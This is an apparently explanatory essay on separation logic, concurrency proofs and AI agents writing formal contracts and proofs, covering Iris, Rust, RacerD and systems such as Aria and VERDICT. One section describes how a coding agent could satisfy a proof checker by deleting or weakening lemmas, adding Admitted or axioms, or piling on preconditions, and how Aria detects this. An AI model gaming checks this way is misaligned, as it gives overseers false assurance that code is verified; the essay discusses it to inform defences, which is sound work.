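All the proofs about transfer so far assume that no other code runs at the same time. A bank's server handles many payments at once, each in its own thread. Suppose account a holds 100 and account b holds 50, and one thread calls transfer(a, b, 30) while another calls transfer(a, b, 20). Afterwards a should hold 50 and b should hold 100. Each thread has its own s and t, and the steps can happen in this order:

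```
thread 1             thread 2              a      b
s := [a]  (100)                           100     50
t := [b]  (50)                            100     50
                     s := [a]  (100)      100     50
                     t := [b]  (50)       100     50
[a] := 70                                  70     50
                     [a] := 80             80     50
                     [b] := 70             80     70
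[b] := 80                                  80     80
```

The two accounts now hold 160 in total, 10 more than they should. If thread 1 had made both its writes before thread 2 made either, the balances would have been 80 and 70. The total would have been right, but the payment of 30 would have been lost.

The sequential proof goes wrong after its first line, where a holds 100. The next line depends on this, but another thread can write to a in between. Similarly, the frame rule guarantees that transfer leaves a third account c alone, but another thread may write to c while transfer runs.

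Checking every possible order in which the threads' steps can run isn't practical. Two transfers of four steps each can interleave in 70 ways. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) calculate in *RacerD* that a tool checking a billion orders a second would need more than 3.4 million years for two threads of 40 instructions each.

### Giving each thread its own memory

Concurrent separation logic avoids looking at the orders at all. Its main rule, where ∥ means "at the same time as", gives each thread a separate piece of memory:

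```
from    {P₁} C₁ {Q₁}   and   {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}
infer   {P₁ * P₂}  C₁ ∥ C₂  {Q₁ * Q₂}
```

If one thread calls transfer(a, b, 30) and the other calls transfer(c, d, 10) on two other accounts, the old sequential proof works for each thread and the rule combines the results. The rule would be unsound with ∧ in place of *, because a write by one thread could falsify an assertion about the same cell in the other thread's proof. The rule doesn't cover the two calls that both use a and b, because their joint precondition would need two cells at address a.

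In *Concurrent Separation Logic*, Brookes and O'Hearn give the example of a program that sorts each half of an array in its own thread. Some earlier methods needed a complicated proof that the threads don't interfere. Others couldn't handle the program because they treated the array as one variable. With \*, a proof can treat the two halves as separate pieces of memory.

In a concurrent proof, assertions also describe what the current thread owns. For example, a ↦ 100 also means that the thread owns the cell at a. *Iris from the ground up* (Jung, Krebbers and colleagues, 2018) explains that no other thread can then read or write that cell, so the proof can treat the code as sequential. The assertion emp means that the thread owns no memory, even if the heap is full.

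### A lock that owns memory

Threads that use the same accounts need a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. In concurrent separation logic, each lock has an invariant, an assertion that describes the memory it protects. A thread that takes the lock becomes the owner of that memory and may assume the invariant. It can break the invariant while it holds the lock, because no other thread can see the memory, but it must restore the invariant before it releases the lock. With I for the invariant, the rule is:

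```
from    {P * I} C {Q * I}
infer   {P}  with the lock do C  {Q}
```

For the two accounts, the invariant could be that a holds some X, b holds some Y, and X + Y = 150. Here is the proof for thread 1:

```
{emp}
    take the lock
{a ↦ X * b ↦ Y,  where X + Y = 150}
    s := [a]
    t := [b]
    [a] := s − 30
{a ↦ X − 30 * b ↦ Y,  where X + Y = 150 and t = Y}
    [b] := t + 30
{a ↦ X − 30 * b ↦ Y + 30,  where X + Y = 150}
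    release the lock
{emp}
```

After the write to a, the accounts hold only 120 and the invariant is false. The write to b restores it. Thread 2 has the same proof with 20 in place of 30. Both threads start and end with emp, so the rule for parallel threads joins the two proofs. If an agent removes the lock to make payments faster, the proof fails at s := [a], because the thread doesn't own a. If the agent instead releases the lock between the two writes, the proof fails at the release, because the total is 120.

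A lock can also transfer memory permanently from one thread to another. In another example from Brookes and O'Hearn, one thread creates a record and puts its address in a shared slot, and a second thread takes the address out and frees the record. The contract for putting the address in the slot is {x ↦ −} put(x) {emp}. The sender still has the address but has lost the right to use it, so a patch that made the sender write to the record after the call would fail verification. These transfers made it hard to prove that the logic is sound. O'Hearn tried for months without success before asking Brookes, who eventually found a proof.

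### Bookkeeping that exists only in the proof

The contract for the locked transfer is weak. Its precondition and postcondition are both emp, and the invariant records only the total, so a function with an empty body would satisfy the contract. Adding a postcondition that a holds 70 wouldn't work, because the other thread may have moved another 20 by then.

The usual solution is ghost state, bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. Let g₁ be the amount that thread 1 has moved so far and g₂ the amount that thread 2 has moved. The lock's invariant becomes:

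```
a ↦ 100 − g₁ − g₂   *   b ↦ 50 + g₁ + g₂
```

Only thread 1's proof may change g₁, and only while the thread holds the lock. Thread 1's contract requires g₁ = 0 at the start and ensures g₁ = 30 at the end, and thread 2 can't change that value. Once both threads have finished, g₁ is 30 and g₂ is 20, so a holds 50 and b holds 100. An empty body now fails verification, because setting g₁ to 30 without moving any money would break the invariant.

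Iris is a framework for proofs of this kind in the proof assistant Rocq. Before Iris, researchers invented a new separation logic for almost every new way of coordinating threads, and these logics were hard to understand or combine. In Iris, the user instead defines a suitable kind of ghost state, including how threads' shares of it fit together, and uses invariants to connect it to real memory. This is flexible enough for programs without locks, in which threads coordinate through single indivisible instructions. But users can rarely tell from the code what the ghost state should be. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, write that a single lemma could take an expert hours or even days, although their code agent proved thousands of lemmas without expert help.

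Verifying whole systems took years. *Separation Logic* gives figures for a commercial operating-system kernel that researchers verified using ideas from concurrent separation logic. Proving 1,300 lines of C took 216,000 lines of Coq. The framework took four person-years and the first module took one more, but the remaining modules, about 900 lines of C, took only six person-months.

### What Rust's types guarantee

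Few programmers will ever write a lock invariant. Rust's compiler enforces part of the same discipline without one. At any moment, a piece of data can have many references that read it or one reference that writes to it, but never both. Function signatures show which kind each function receives:

```
fn transfer(a: &mut Account, b: &mut Account, n: u64)
fn statement(a: &Account) -> String
```

Here &mut marks the only usable reference, which allows writing, and a plain & marks a shared one, which normally allows only reading. For simple data, the signature works like a "modifies" line. The function transfer can change a and b but not another account c that the caller holds, and the function statement can't change the account it's given. The rule also applies across threads, so the compiler rejects the program in which two threads write to the same accounts without a lock. The compiler tracks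 changes of ownership too. In an example from *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018), one thread sends a list to another, and the compiler rejects any later attempt by the sender to use it.

The rule is too strict for some purposes. For example, threads that use a lock to change the same data each need a reference to it. Rust's standard library has types that allow writes through a shared reference, which Rust programmers call interior mutability. Mutex combines data with a lock and gives access only to the thread that holds the lock. RefCell, for use within one thread, checks the many-readers-or-one-writer rule while the program runs and raises an error if the code breaks it. These types rely internally on code marked "unsafe", which can use raw pointers whose aliasing the compiler doesn't track.

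These types let a function change state that its signature seems to rule out changing. An agent could add the usage counter to transfer as a global atomic integer, which any thread can update through a shared reference. The patch would compile with no unsafe code and no change to the signature. Separation logic would require the contract to mention the counter, but Rust's types don't.

Unsafe code is a bigger worry because a mistake in one library could undermine the guarantees for every program that uses it. Jung and colleagues used Iris to study this in a simplified version of Rust. They proved that a program that follows the typing rules never has undefined behaviour, such as a data race or a use of freed memory, as long as each library containing unsafe code meets a condition derived from its interface. They then proved that versions of Mutex, RefCell, Arc and several other library types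 meet this condition. Their proofs give each type two meanings, one for owning a value and one for sharing it. A thread can only read a shared ordinary number, but it can write to the contents of a shared Mutex after taking the lock.

The work also uncovered a bug in Rust itself. However, the simplified language leaves out some features, including the weaker ordering of memory operations that real processors allow. Ralf Jung's blog post on the project, *RustBelt* (2017), adds that the model doesn't cover the clean-up Rust performs after a panic, its term for a fatal error. If an agent writes a new library with unsafe code, that library needs its own proof.

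Memory safety also isn't enough to protect the customer's money. Suppose a Rust version of transfer locks an account to read the balance, releases the lock, and takes it again to write the new balance. This program compiles and has no data race, but two threads running it can lose the payment of 30.

### Finding races without a proof

Java's types don't enforce Rust's rule, so Java programmers need another way to find data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. In 2016, researchers at Facebook were building a tool to prove that Java programs had no data races. Engineers then asked them for help converting part of the Android app's News Feed from one thread to several. The researchers set proofs aside and built RacerD, an analyser on top of Infer that looks for likely races.

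For each method, RacerD records which fields the code reads or writes, how many locks it holds at that point, which threads it may run on, and whether the object is new and still private to the thread. It then compares the methods of a class in pairs. It reports a race if all of the following are true:

- both methods use the same expression for the memory, such as this.balance
- at least one of them writes
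- at least one of them holds no lock
- they can run at the same time
- neither is using private memory

RacerD never examines an interleaving, an idea its designers took from concurrent separation logic.

Because of this simplicity, RacerD misses some races. It doesn't check that two methods hold the same lock, so it reports nothing if they use different ones. It also misses races where the code refers to one object by two different names. Blackshear and colleagues tried adding analyses to catch more races, but these produced too many false alarms to deploy. RacerD would also accept a Java version of the transfer that releases its lock between reading and writing, because every access happens under a lock.

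Even so, the tool was useful. By 2018, Facebook's programmers had resolved more than 2,500 of its reports before the code reached users. They resolved hundreds of these by making real changes to the code, but hundreds of others only by adding notes about which threads a method runs on. More than half of code changes took less than 12 minutes to check, compared with about 130 minutes for the whole Android app. The company knew of only three races that RacerD had missed during the News Feed conversion, all because of bugs in the tool that its developers later fixed. Others may have gone unnoticed.

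Programmers fixed about half of RacerD's reports in the same change. Blackshear and colleagues guess that around 20% of the reports were false alarms. They reason that programmers at Facebook fixed only 70% of reports even from a perfectly accurate analyser, so about 30% of RacerD's reports probably went unfixed for other reasons.

In *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) tried to explain why RacerD raised so few false alarms. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every race reported by an idealised version of the tool can happen. The theorem assumes two threads, a single lock that the code always releases properly, no recursion and no global variables. Its most important assumption is that the program can take either branch of every "if". Some code violates this by testing a flag to decide whether it may touch the data, and RacerD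 can then report an impossible race. Facebook's engineers said that most of their product code used simple locks instead. The theorem covers a variant called RacerDX, which made 10% to 57% fewer reports than RacerD on a set of open-source projects. The theorem doesn't limit how many races either tool can miss.

### Databases, networks and crashes

Locks and ownership protect memory inside one program, but other programs can write to the same database, and the verifier usually doesn't check the database's own code. It relies instead on a model of each database call, which is a contract that someone writes by hand and nobody proves. The model is therefore part of the trusted base.

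The simplest model treats a table like the heap. Let row(a, 100) mean that the table contains a row for account a with balance 100, and that this program owns the row:

```
{row(a, 100)}  write(a, 70)  {row(a, 70)}
```

The frame rule then guarantees that every other row stays the same. But a database can refuse a write, and a network can fail before the reply arrives. A more realistic model, where ∨ means "or", includes these cases:

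```
{row(a, 100)}
    result := write(a, 70)
{  (result = ok       ∧  row(a, 70))
 ∨ (result = refused  ∧  row(a, 100))
 ∨ (result = timeout  ∧  (row(a, 70) ∨ row(a, 100)))  }
```

Suppose an agent adds code that retries a call after a timeout. Repeating write(a, 70) is harmless in this model, because the balance ends at 70 either way. If the call instead tells the database to subtract 30, a second attempt can leave 40, so a proof that the customer paid only once fails, as it should. The proof would have passed in the simpler model, which has no timeouts. This model still leaves out delayed requests, which may reach the database after the timeout and overwrite a later payment.

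The frame is also only as reliable as the model. Many databases support triggers, which are rules that automatically make further changes after a write. If a trigger adds a line to an audit table whenever a balance changes, a proof with that table in its frame will be wrong, because the table did not stay the same. The verifier also can't confirm that the program owns the row, because another service may update it. A database transaction can serve as a lock, but only if its settings keep other transactions from interfering. Someone has to get all of this right for each external call that matters. Side effects blocked some of the tasks in SWE-Proof, a test of verification on real repository changes.

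If the power fails after transfer has written 70 to a's row but before it has updated b's, the customer loses 30. An ordinary triple allows this because it covers only runs that finish. Researchers who verify storage systems therefore add a crash condition to the triple, which must hold if the machine stops at any point. For transfer, it could require the balances after a restart to be either 100 and 50 or 70 and 80.

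Storage systems often achieve this with a write-ahead log. The program first saves both new balances to a log on disk and marks the log complete, and only then updates the accounts. After a crash, recovery code applies a complete log and discards an incomplete one. The proof has to cover a crash at any step, including during recovery. It also needs assumptions about the disk, for example that data the disk reports as saved will survive a power failure.

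FSCQ, the first verified file system that survives crashes, shows that people can do this for real software. According to *Separation Logic*, FSCQ's code and proof together take 31,000 lines, compared with 3,000 lines of C for a related unverified system. The first version took several person-years, including the work on the logic, but experiments suggested that later changes would take less work.

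Kan and colleagues list three newer projects on crash-safe storage in the Go language, all based on Iris: Perennial, GoJournal and DaisyNFS. DaisyNFS, a file server, runs each operation as a transaction. A verified layer underneath handles threads and crashes, so the operations can be proved correct using sequential reasoning. This design could suit changes written by agents, as long as the agents change only the operations.

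### What happens between the start and the end

A contract that compares only the start and end states can miss what happens in between. Suppose an agent writes a function that makes a customer's file readable by everyone, copies it, and then restores the original permissions. Any program on the machine could read the file before the permissions are restored, but an ordinary contract accepts the function because the final state is the same as if the file had stayed private.

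The order of events can matter too. If the payment succeeds, a version of transfer that emails a receipt before saving the payment ends in the same state as one that emails it afterwards. To tell them apart, a proof can keep a history as ghost state, with an entry for each email and each saved payment. The contract can then require the payment to come first. Brookes and O'Hearn cite several logics that support this kind of reasoning. The reasoning works only if the models of the email and database calls add those entries to the history.

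Timing is harder to specify, because a triple doesn't cover how long anything takes. An agent could make transfer hold the bank's only lock while it waits for a slow fraud-checking service. The function would still meet its contract, but every other payment would have to wait. A password check that takes slightly longer when more characters are right would also meet its contract, although an attacker could use the delay to guess the password.

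Threads can deadlock, which means that each waits forever for a lock another holds. Suppose each account has its own lock, and one thread moves money from a to b while another moves money from b to a. Each can take its first lock and then wait for the other's. A common way to prevent this is to make every thread take the locks in the same order. A proof of partial correctness doesn't rule out deadlock, because it only covers calls that finish. Chalice, a verifier based on implicit dynamic frames, also supports proofs about deadlock.

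## Can AI write the contracts and proofs?

Lock invariants, ghost state and crash conditions never run as part of the program, and until recently experts wrote nearly all of them by hand. An AI that takes over this work has to write the statement to be proved, for example that transfer(a, b, 30) turns balances of 100 and 50 into 70 and 80, and then prove it.

Only proofs come with a reliable check, because the kernel of a proof assistant accepts or rejects each one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for a language model. It doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The kernel can't check whether a statement, such as a contract, covers everything it should. If an agent writes a contract for `transfer` that covers account `a` and leaves out account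 `b`, the kernel will accept a correct proof of it.

Proving a statement can take far more work than writing it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, but hardly anyone needs to read them, because mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what the theorem means. A bank's transfer function has no such agreed statement, so someone has to decide what it should do with overdrafts, fees and transfers from an account to itself.

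### Proving what experts have stated

The best evidence on separation logic comes from Kan and colleagues, who tested an AI on Iris, the framework for proofs about concurrent programs. Its four core modules contain 4,257 lemmas that experts had proved. Kan and colleagues removed each proof, kept the lemma's statement, and had Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, write a new proof. The agent could read the surrounding definitions and lemmas, but it had no network access or version history, so it couldn't look up the removed proof.

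Their system, Aria, is mostly a program that checks the agent's work. After each attempt, it runs Rocq on the file one step at a time. If a step fails, the agent gets the line number, the error message and the goal still unproved. For example, an agent proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" might use the fact P where it needs Q. The report would give that line's number and show that Q is still to be proved. The agent can revise its proof up to 30 times, with its earlier attempts in view. Some proof commands search forever, so the program stops any step that runs for more than 300 seconds.

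Earlier AI systems for Rocq had proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests, which were mostly about sequential code. Their designers had built in a fixed way of searching for proofs. Aria leaves the strategy to the agent, and it proved every lemma in four collections:

| Collection | Lemmas, all proved | Proved at first attempt | Most retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core, in Rocq | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
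| Rust library proofs from RustBelt, in Rocq | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, on regular languages, in Rocq | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Parts of Iris not yet ported to Lean | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The RustBelt lemmas are the closest to ordinary software. They include the proofs that Mutex, RefCell and Arc hide their unsafe code safely, and they averaged about 12 minutes each, roughly twice as long as the other Rocq lemmas. The reglang lemmas involve no shared memory, but an earlier AI prover had proved barely one in eight of them.

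### Had the model seen the answers?

The original Iris proofs are public, so Claude may have read them in training. One of Kan and colleagues' two replies is that Aria's proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-line proofs. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model that had learned the idea of a proof could easily write it differently.

The 72 lemmas in Lean are better evidence. They come from three files that nobody had ported to Lean, so no Lean proofs existed for the model to reproduce. But the same files have public proofs in Rocq, which may have been in its training data, so the model could have translated ideas from those. To rule this out, someone would have to test an agent on lemmas about a program written after the model's training ended.

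I worry less about memorization than about how much the lemma statements helped the agent. Much of an expert's work on a long proof is choosing the lemmas, and here experts had already chosen the definitions, the ghost state and the order of the steps. The agent often looked for a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof. Smaller steps also seem to help. The Lean port splits the material of those three files into 72 lemmas, while the Rocq version has 49. The agent proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt and needed at most one retry for the rest, compared with 75.5% and up to four retries for the Rocq version. The two versions use different proof assistants, so the splitting may not explain the whole gap.

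An agent proving new concurrent code correct has to work out the steps of the proof itself. For the locked version of transfer, it would have to come up with the invariant that the two balances add up to 150, and then with the ghost state that records how much each thread has moved. The Fermat proof is some reason for optimism, since Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way, but Claude had a published proof to follow.

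Many of the Iris lemmas are also about the logic itself rather than any program. The largest difficulty was in the module that defines how shares of ghost state combine. Proof tasks taken from real programs are closer to what a coding agent would face. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 such tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, and the SL-VC benchmark contains 208 proof obligations from C code.

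Agents have also written verified programs from scratch, as Microsoft researchers describe in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026). The researchers first trained models on more than a million lines of code and proofs in F\*, a language for verified programming, and in Pulse, its extension for separation logic (unrelated to Infer's Pulse engine). Those models weren't good enough to verify textbook algorithms, and the researchers gave up for a while. By early 2026, they had used AI to build six sequential and two concurrent libraries with proofs. This is a small sample, but here the agents had to produce the intermediate steps as well as the proofs.

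### Satisfying the checker without proving the lemma

Kleppmann's argument assumes that the statement stays fixed while the model works on the proof. A coding agent can edit the whole file. Suppose the file contains this lemma about transfer:

```
before:   a ↦ 100 * b ↦ 50
after:    a ↦ 70  * b ↦ 80
```

An agent that can't prove the lemma could delete it. It could replace b ↦ 80 with b ↦ −, which means only that b's cell still exists. It could also end the proof with Admitted, a Rocq command that accepts a lemma without a proof, or add the lemma as an axiom. Rocq could accept the file after any of these changes with its kernel working correctly.

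Aria blocks each of these. Before an edit takes effect, Aria rejects it if it adds Admitted or an axiom. After each turn, it checks that every target lemma is still there and its statement is unchanged. Kan and colleagues conclude that a sound checker is necessary but not sufficient, and that people easily overlook this when they let an agent edit files freely.

These protections work because someone else had already written the lemmas, so the program could compare the file with them. When one agent writes the code, the contract and the proof in a single change, the program has no earlier statement to check against.

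### Writing contracts for a whole program

VERDICT, a system from Lin and colleagues that gives each function its own AI agent, starts from C code without contracts and writes preconditions, postconditions, "assigns" lines and loop invariants. The deductive verifier Frama-C then checks them with automatic solvers to try to prove that the program has no runtime errors, such as invalid memory access or division by zero.

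An agent starts its proof without waiting for other agents to finish. For example, the agent for pay_rent would read the body of transfer, guess its contract, and start proving pay_rent on that assumption. When the agent for transfer publishes the real contract, the two agents resolve any conflict between it and the guessed one.

The largest test was a parser for X.509 certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. A parser like this is a natural target for attackers because it reads data from strangers. The code has 210 functions in about 20,000 lines, and its chains of calls are up to 16 deep. Its developers had needed months of expert work to verify that it has no runtime errors. Lin and colleagues ran VERDICT and two earlier systems on it with Claude Opus 4.5:

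| System | Runtime-error goals proved | Specification goals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 minutes |
| PREGUSS | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 minutes |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 minutes |

A runtime-error goal is a check such as "this pointer is valid here". The specification goals are the contracts and loop invariants the agents wrote, including the preconditions each call must meet.

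The 100% may depend on contracts that the verifier failed to prove. Suppose the agents write a contract stating that the function field_length returns at most 64, and another function copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer. The verifier can prove that the copy is safe by assuming the contract. If the proof of that contract is among the 9.4% that failed, field_length might return 70, and the copy would overwrite whatever comes after the buffer. This is presumably why Lin and colleagues write that VERDICT rules out "nearly all" potential runtime errors. Someone would have to work through the unproved goals before relying on the result.

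Much of VERDICT's success on programs with long chains of calls comes from letting a caller's agent request a better contract for the function being called. When Lin and colleagues switched this off, the share of specification goals proved on two smaller parts of the parser fell from 99.7% to 81%. Switching it off made almost no difference on programs with short chains of calls. The models in these tests were several versions behind the newest ones, which would probably do better.

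### Which contracts need a reader

If every proof goal is proved, nobody has to read most of the contracts that an AI writes, because an internal contract is a step in a larger proof, and a bad step can't make the larger proof succeed. For example, if the agent for `transfer` writes a wrong postcondition, the proof of `transfer`'s body fails. If the postcondition is true but too weak, the proof of a caller fails.

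This doesn't apply to the contracts at the edge of the program. Lin and colleagues show that once all the agents have finished and every goal is proved, the program has no runtime errors as long as callers meet the preconditions of its entry functions, which nothing else in the program calls. But an agent can always make its own proof easier by adding a precondition. If several agents pass that requirement up to their callers, the parser's entry function might end up requiring that a certificate is at least ten bytes long. If an attacker then sent a nine-byte certificate, the parser could crash even though the proof is correct, because the guarantee doesn't cover certificates that short.

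Lin and colleagues measure the quality of specifications by the share of goals that Frama-C proves. This doesn't detect the problem, because a stronger precondition can raise the score but never lower it. In the extreme case, a function whose precondition is always false passes every check, since no call can meet it. Nothing suggests that VERDICT's agents did this on purpose, but a person should read the preconditions of the entry functions, which are far fewer than 210.

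Someone also needs to read the "assigns" lines, because VERDICT's agents write them by looking at what the code does. If a patch made an unwanted write to the usage counter, that write would end up in the contract, as it would with bi-abduction.

### Lists and trees

Lin and colleagues left out one candidate program, atomthreads, because it uses linked lists. They also say that neither VERDICT nor the other two systems can handle trees. Reynolds and O'Hearn developed separation logic for these structures.

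Proofs about data structures such as lists require recursive definitions and lemmas, like those in the VeriFast proof about adding a node to a list. Lin and colleagues write that these are still challenging for AI models to produce.

In the VeriFast study, Fan and colleagues tested ten AI models on 303 C functions, and the models had to write most of this material themselves. VERDICT's figures therefore can't be assumed to hold for programs that keep their data in linked structures. Writing a Frama-C-style contract for a parser's arrays is a different task from writing a separation-logic contract for a tree, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

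The difficulty may not last. Aria proved all of RustBelt's lemmas, many of which are about ownership of shared memory, and the libraries in Pulse also needed contracts about such ownership. There is not yet a test in which agents write and prove separation-logic contracts for a large existing program with lists, trees and locks.

### Copying a program into Lean

An agent can also rewrite existing code in a proof assistant and prove theorems about the copy, instead of adding contracts to the original. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. By November 2026, agents had rewritten 4,071 of its functions, about 16% of the whole, in Lean. The rewritten code and proofs came to 613,318 lines, including 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

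One of these functions computes how many numbers a Python range contains. For example, a range that starts at 0, stops before 10 and goes up in steps of 3 contains four numbers (0, 3, 6 and 9). The agent copied the C code almost line by line, including the way C's unsigned integers wrap round. The copy divides by the step, and each proof about it assumes that the step isn't zero. The C code also asserts this, so the callers have to guarantee it.

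For each function, the agents first ran the copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs to see if they matched, and only then wrote proofs. A function counted as done when a second agent, which hadn't written the copy, had reviewed and accepted the work. A review by another AI is weaker than a kernel check, but a kernel check can't show whether a theorem is worth proving.

The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Some of the odd cases that Andrews and Zhang describe involve side effects. For example, looking up a key in a dictionary can change the dictionary while the search is still going on. Python objects can define their own equality test, which the lookup runs, and that test can modify the dictionary.

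The project therefore shows well that writing statements can find bugs, but it is much weaker as a guarantee about side effects, because the proofs are about the Lean copy and only tests connect that copy to the C code. The count of functions also leaves out code that Andrews and Zhang considered to have nothing to check, such as memory bookkeeping, which is where a C program tends to free a cell too early or write to one it no longer owns.

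Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but write that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. In their view, specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. They work for a company that sells help with both, but Lin and colleagues also treat specifications as the main bottleneck for programs with many functions.

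### Proofs about compiled libraries

The largest project so far avoids most of the second job by using one simple statement for every program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running open-source code on huge numbers of generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. Programmers had already written small test programs that pass an input to each library.

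Claude turned those tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and have roughly this form:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
the compiled program exits normally, with no crash,
memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The number of inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years in libraries that people had chosen specifically to look for crashes.

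Readers can understand this statement without knowing what the library is for, and they don't have to trust Claude to have written it well. Claude presumably had to find invariants for the code inside each library, but the kernel checks those as part of the proof. Because the proof is about compiled code, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted either. The Bun rewrite lost a call in its release builds, which a proof about the source code could have missed. A proof about the released binary would be about the code that users run.

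The drawback is that the statement is weak. A library that decodes images could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy it, as would the transfer function that adds money to both accounts. The theorem also needs no frame, because it covers a whole program from start to exit, so there is no caller with other data that the program must leave alone. If a change made a library overwrite some of its caller's data with wrong but valid values, the program could still exit normally. The guarantee also covers only the code that those test programs reach, which may not be the whole library.

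The proofs use a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. The binaries include musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them with a different C library, glibc, when the program starts. The existing proof doesn't cover a library compiled for x86, because that is a different binary.

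*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder verification is in the common case of C programs that use glibc on x86. In mid-September 2026, the companies Zellic and V12 began building a model of x86 programs in Lean, using AI models and expert guidance. A plain C program with glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main function begins as one with musl on RISC-V, partly because glibc picks highly optimised routines for the processor it finds. For example, the string comparison routine that glibc picked for the test machine has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions for the musl routine on RISC-V.

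By the end of October, they had proved a security property for every run of one small program compiled with glibc. The property can hold even if the program crashes or gets stuck during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden before then. Someone told only that the program was "verified" would probably not expect that.

The assumptions matter most for shared state. The model covers only single-threaded programs, and the proof assumes that nothing outside interferes with the process. This excludes programs in which two threads update the same account and programs whose memory another process can write to. A fuzz test usually passes a library one input and waits for it to finish, so a theorem based on such a test doesn't cover two threads using the library at once. Extending these proofs to threads would require a model of how x86 or RISC-V orders the reads and writes of different threads,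 and invariants for every lock. Aria's results suggest that AI could do much of the proving once those exist.

### What the proofs cost

The time needed to write proofs has fallen a great deal. Aria's run on the Iris core took 380 hours of model time, or about 16 days, for proofs that can each take an expert hours or days. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line compiler proof that took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and would have taken months by hand.

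An Iris lemma took 321 seconds on average, but the hardest took 4.7 hours, and one lemma in reglang took 5.8 hours. In the bank with 1,000 functions, a new precondition for transfer led to 18 proofs. If each took as long as an average Iris lemma, an agent would need just over an hour and a half to write them one after another, or about 27 hours in the worst case of 301 proofs. Most callers would probably be easier to prove than an Iris lemma, and several agents could work in parallel. But even an hour is longer than the 15 to 20 minutes that Facebook allowed Infer, so slow proofs might have to run between the review and the release.

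VERDICT finished the certificate parser 12 times faster than PREGUSS, but its AI use cost 2.7 times as much with Opus. Kan and colleagues used a Claude Code subscription, which they say was much cheaper than paying for each request, so it's hard to convert their 380 hours into a price.

Cheaper models can write some of the proofs. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.7 both proved all 40 Iris lemmas in a set with short proofs, but Kimi took about seven times as long. On lemmas that needed more than about 50 lines, Kimi often failed even after 30 retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines. A team could try the cheaper model first and send only the failures to the stronger one, since the kernel rejects a bad proof whichever model wrote it.

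AI-written proofs are also very long. The proofs for the 123 libraries total 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but a billion lines of Rocq according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). The two may be counting different things. By either count, there are more than 700,000 lines of proof for each test program, which no person will ever read.

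Nobody has to read a proof to trust it, but someone has to keep it working when the code changes. The first version of an Aria proof is often long and brittle. In one example, the expert's proof handled all the routine cases with a single command, while the agent's proof listed them one by one. If an edit to a definition adds or removes a case, the list no longer matches the cases. Kan and colleagues therefore have a second agent rewrite each accepted proof to make it shorter and independent of the number and order of the cases, and Rocq checks it again. They didn't test whether the rewritten proofs are less likely to break after later edits. For code that agents change many times a day, the effort of repairing proofs could matter more than the effort of writing them.

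## What happened when real repository changes were verified?

A coding agent usually starts from a bug report in plain English and changes a few lines in a large repository that has no contracts. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether formal verification can work in this setting. It builds on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents with 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Almost half of the issues come from the web framework Django. Each issue has a fix that the maintainers accepted, and an agent resolves the issue if its patch passes hidden tests. For each issue, SWE-Proof adds a formal specification, a version of the fix that provably meets it, and evidence that the specification is a good one.

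### From a bug report to a theorem

One of the issues concerns the plotting library Matplotlib. For one style of histogram, the axis doesn't stretch far enough and part of the plot is missing. The old code computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points, which can leave out the outermost ones. The specification requires the smallest box around all the points:

```
every point (x, y):  xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax  and  ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax
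some point has x = xmin, and some point has x = xmax
some point has y = ymin, and some point has y = ymax
```

The first line alone would allow a box a thousand times too big. The other two make it fit tightly.

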